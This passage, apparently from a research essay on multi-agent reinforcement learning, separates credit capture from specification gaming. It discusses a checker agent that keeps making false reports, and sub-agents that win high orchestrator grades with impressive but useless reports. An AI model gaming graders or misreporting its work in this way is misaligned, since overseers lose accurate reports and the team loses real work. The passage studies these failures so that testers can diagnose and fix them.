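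The checker makes the same false reports throughout, so testers can't diagnose the failure from its behaviour alone. Each update comes from a particular reward, and testers can find out what received that reward, so the choice of boundary isn't arbitrary, even though the objection is right that an agent has no permanent boundary. If the checker gets its old bonus and a share of the team's reward at the same time, testers need to apply the three measurements once for each reward.

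The two failures are hardest to tell apart when sub-agents are trained on grades from an orchestrator. If a grade is meant to estimate how much a sub-agent helped the team, it is credit, and a sub-agent that earns high grades with impressive but useless reports has captured credit. If the designers chose the graded quality as a goal in its own right, the grade is a reward, and the same reports are specification gaming. Zhang notes that agents with individual rewards may come to favour sub-tasks that are easy to solve. Whether we call that capture or gaming, the developers would have to change how the orchestrator grades.
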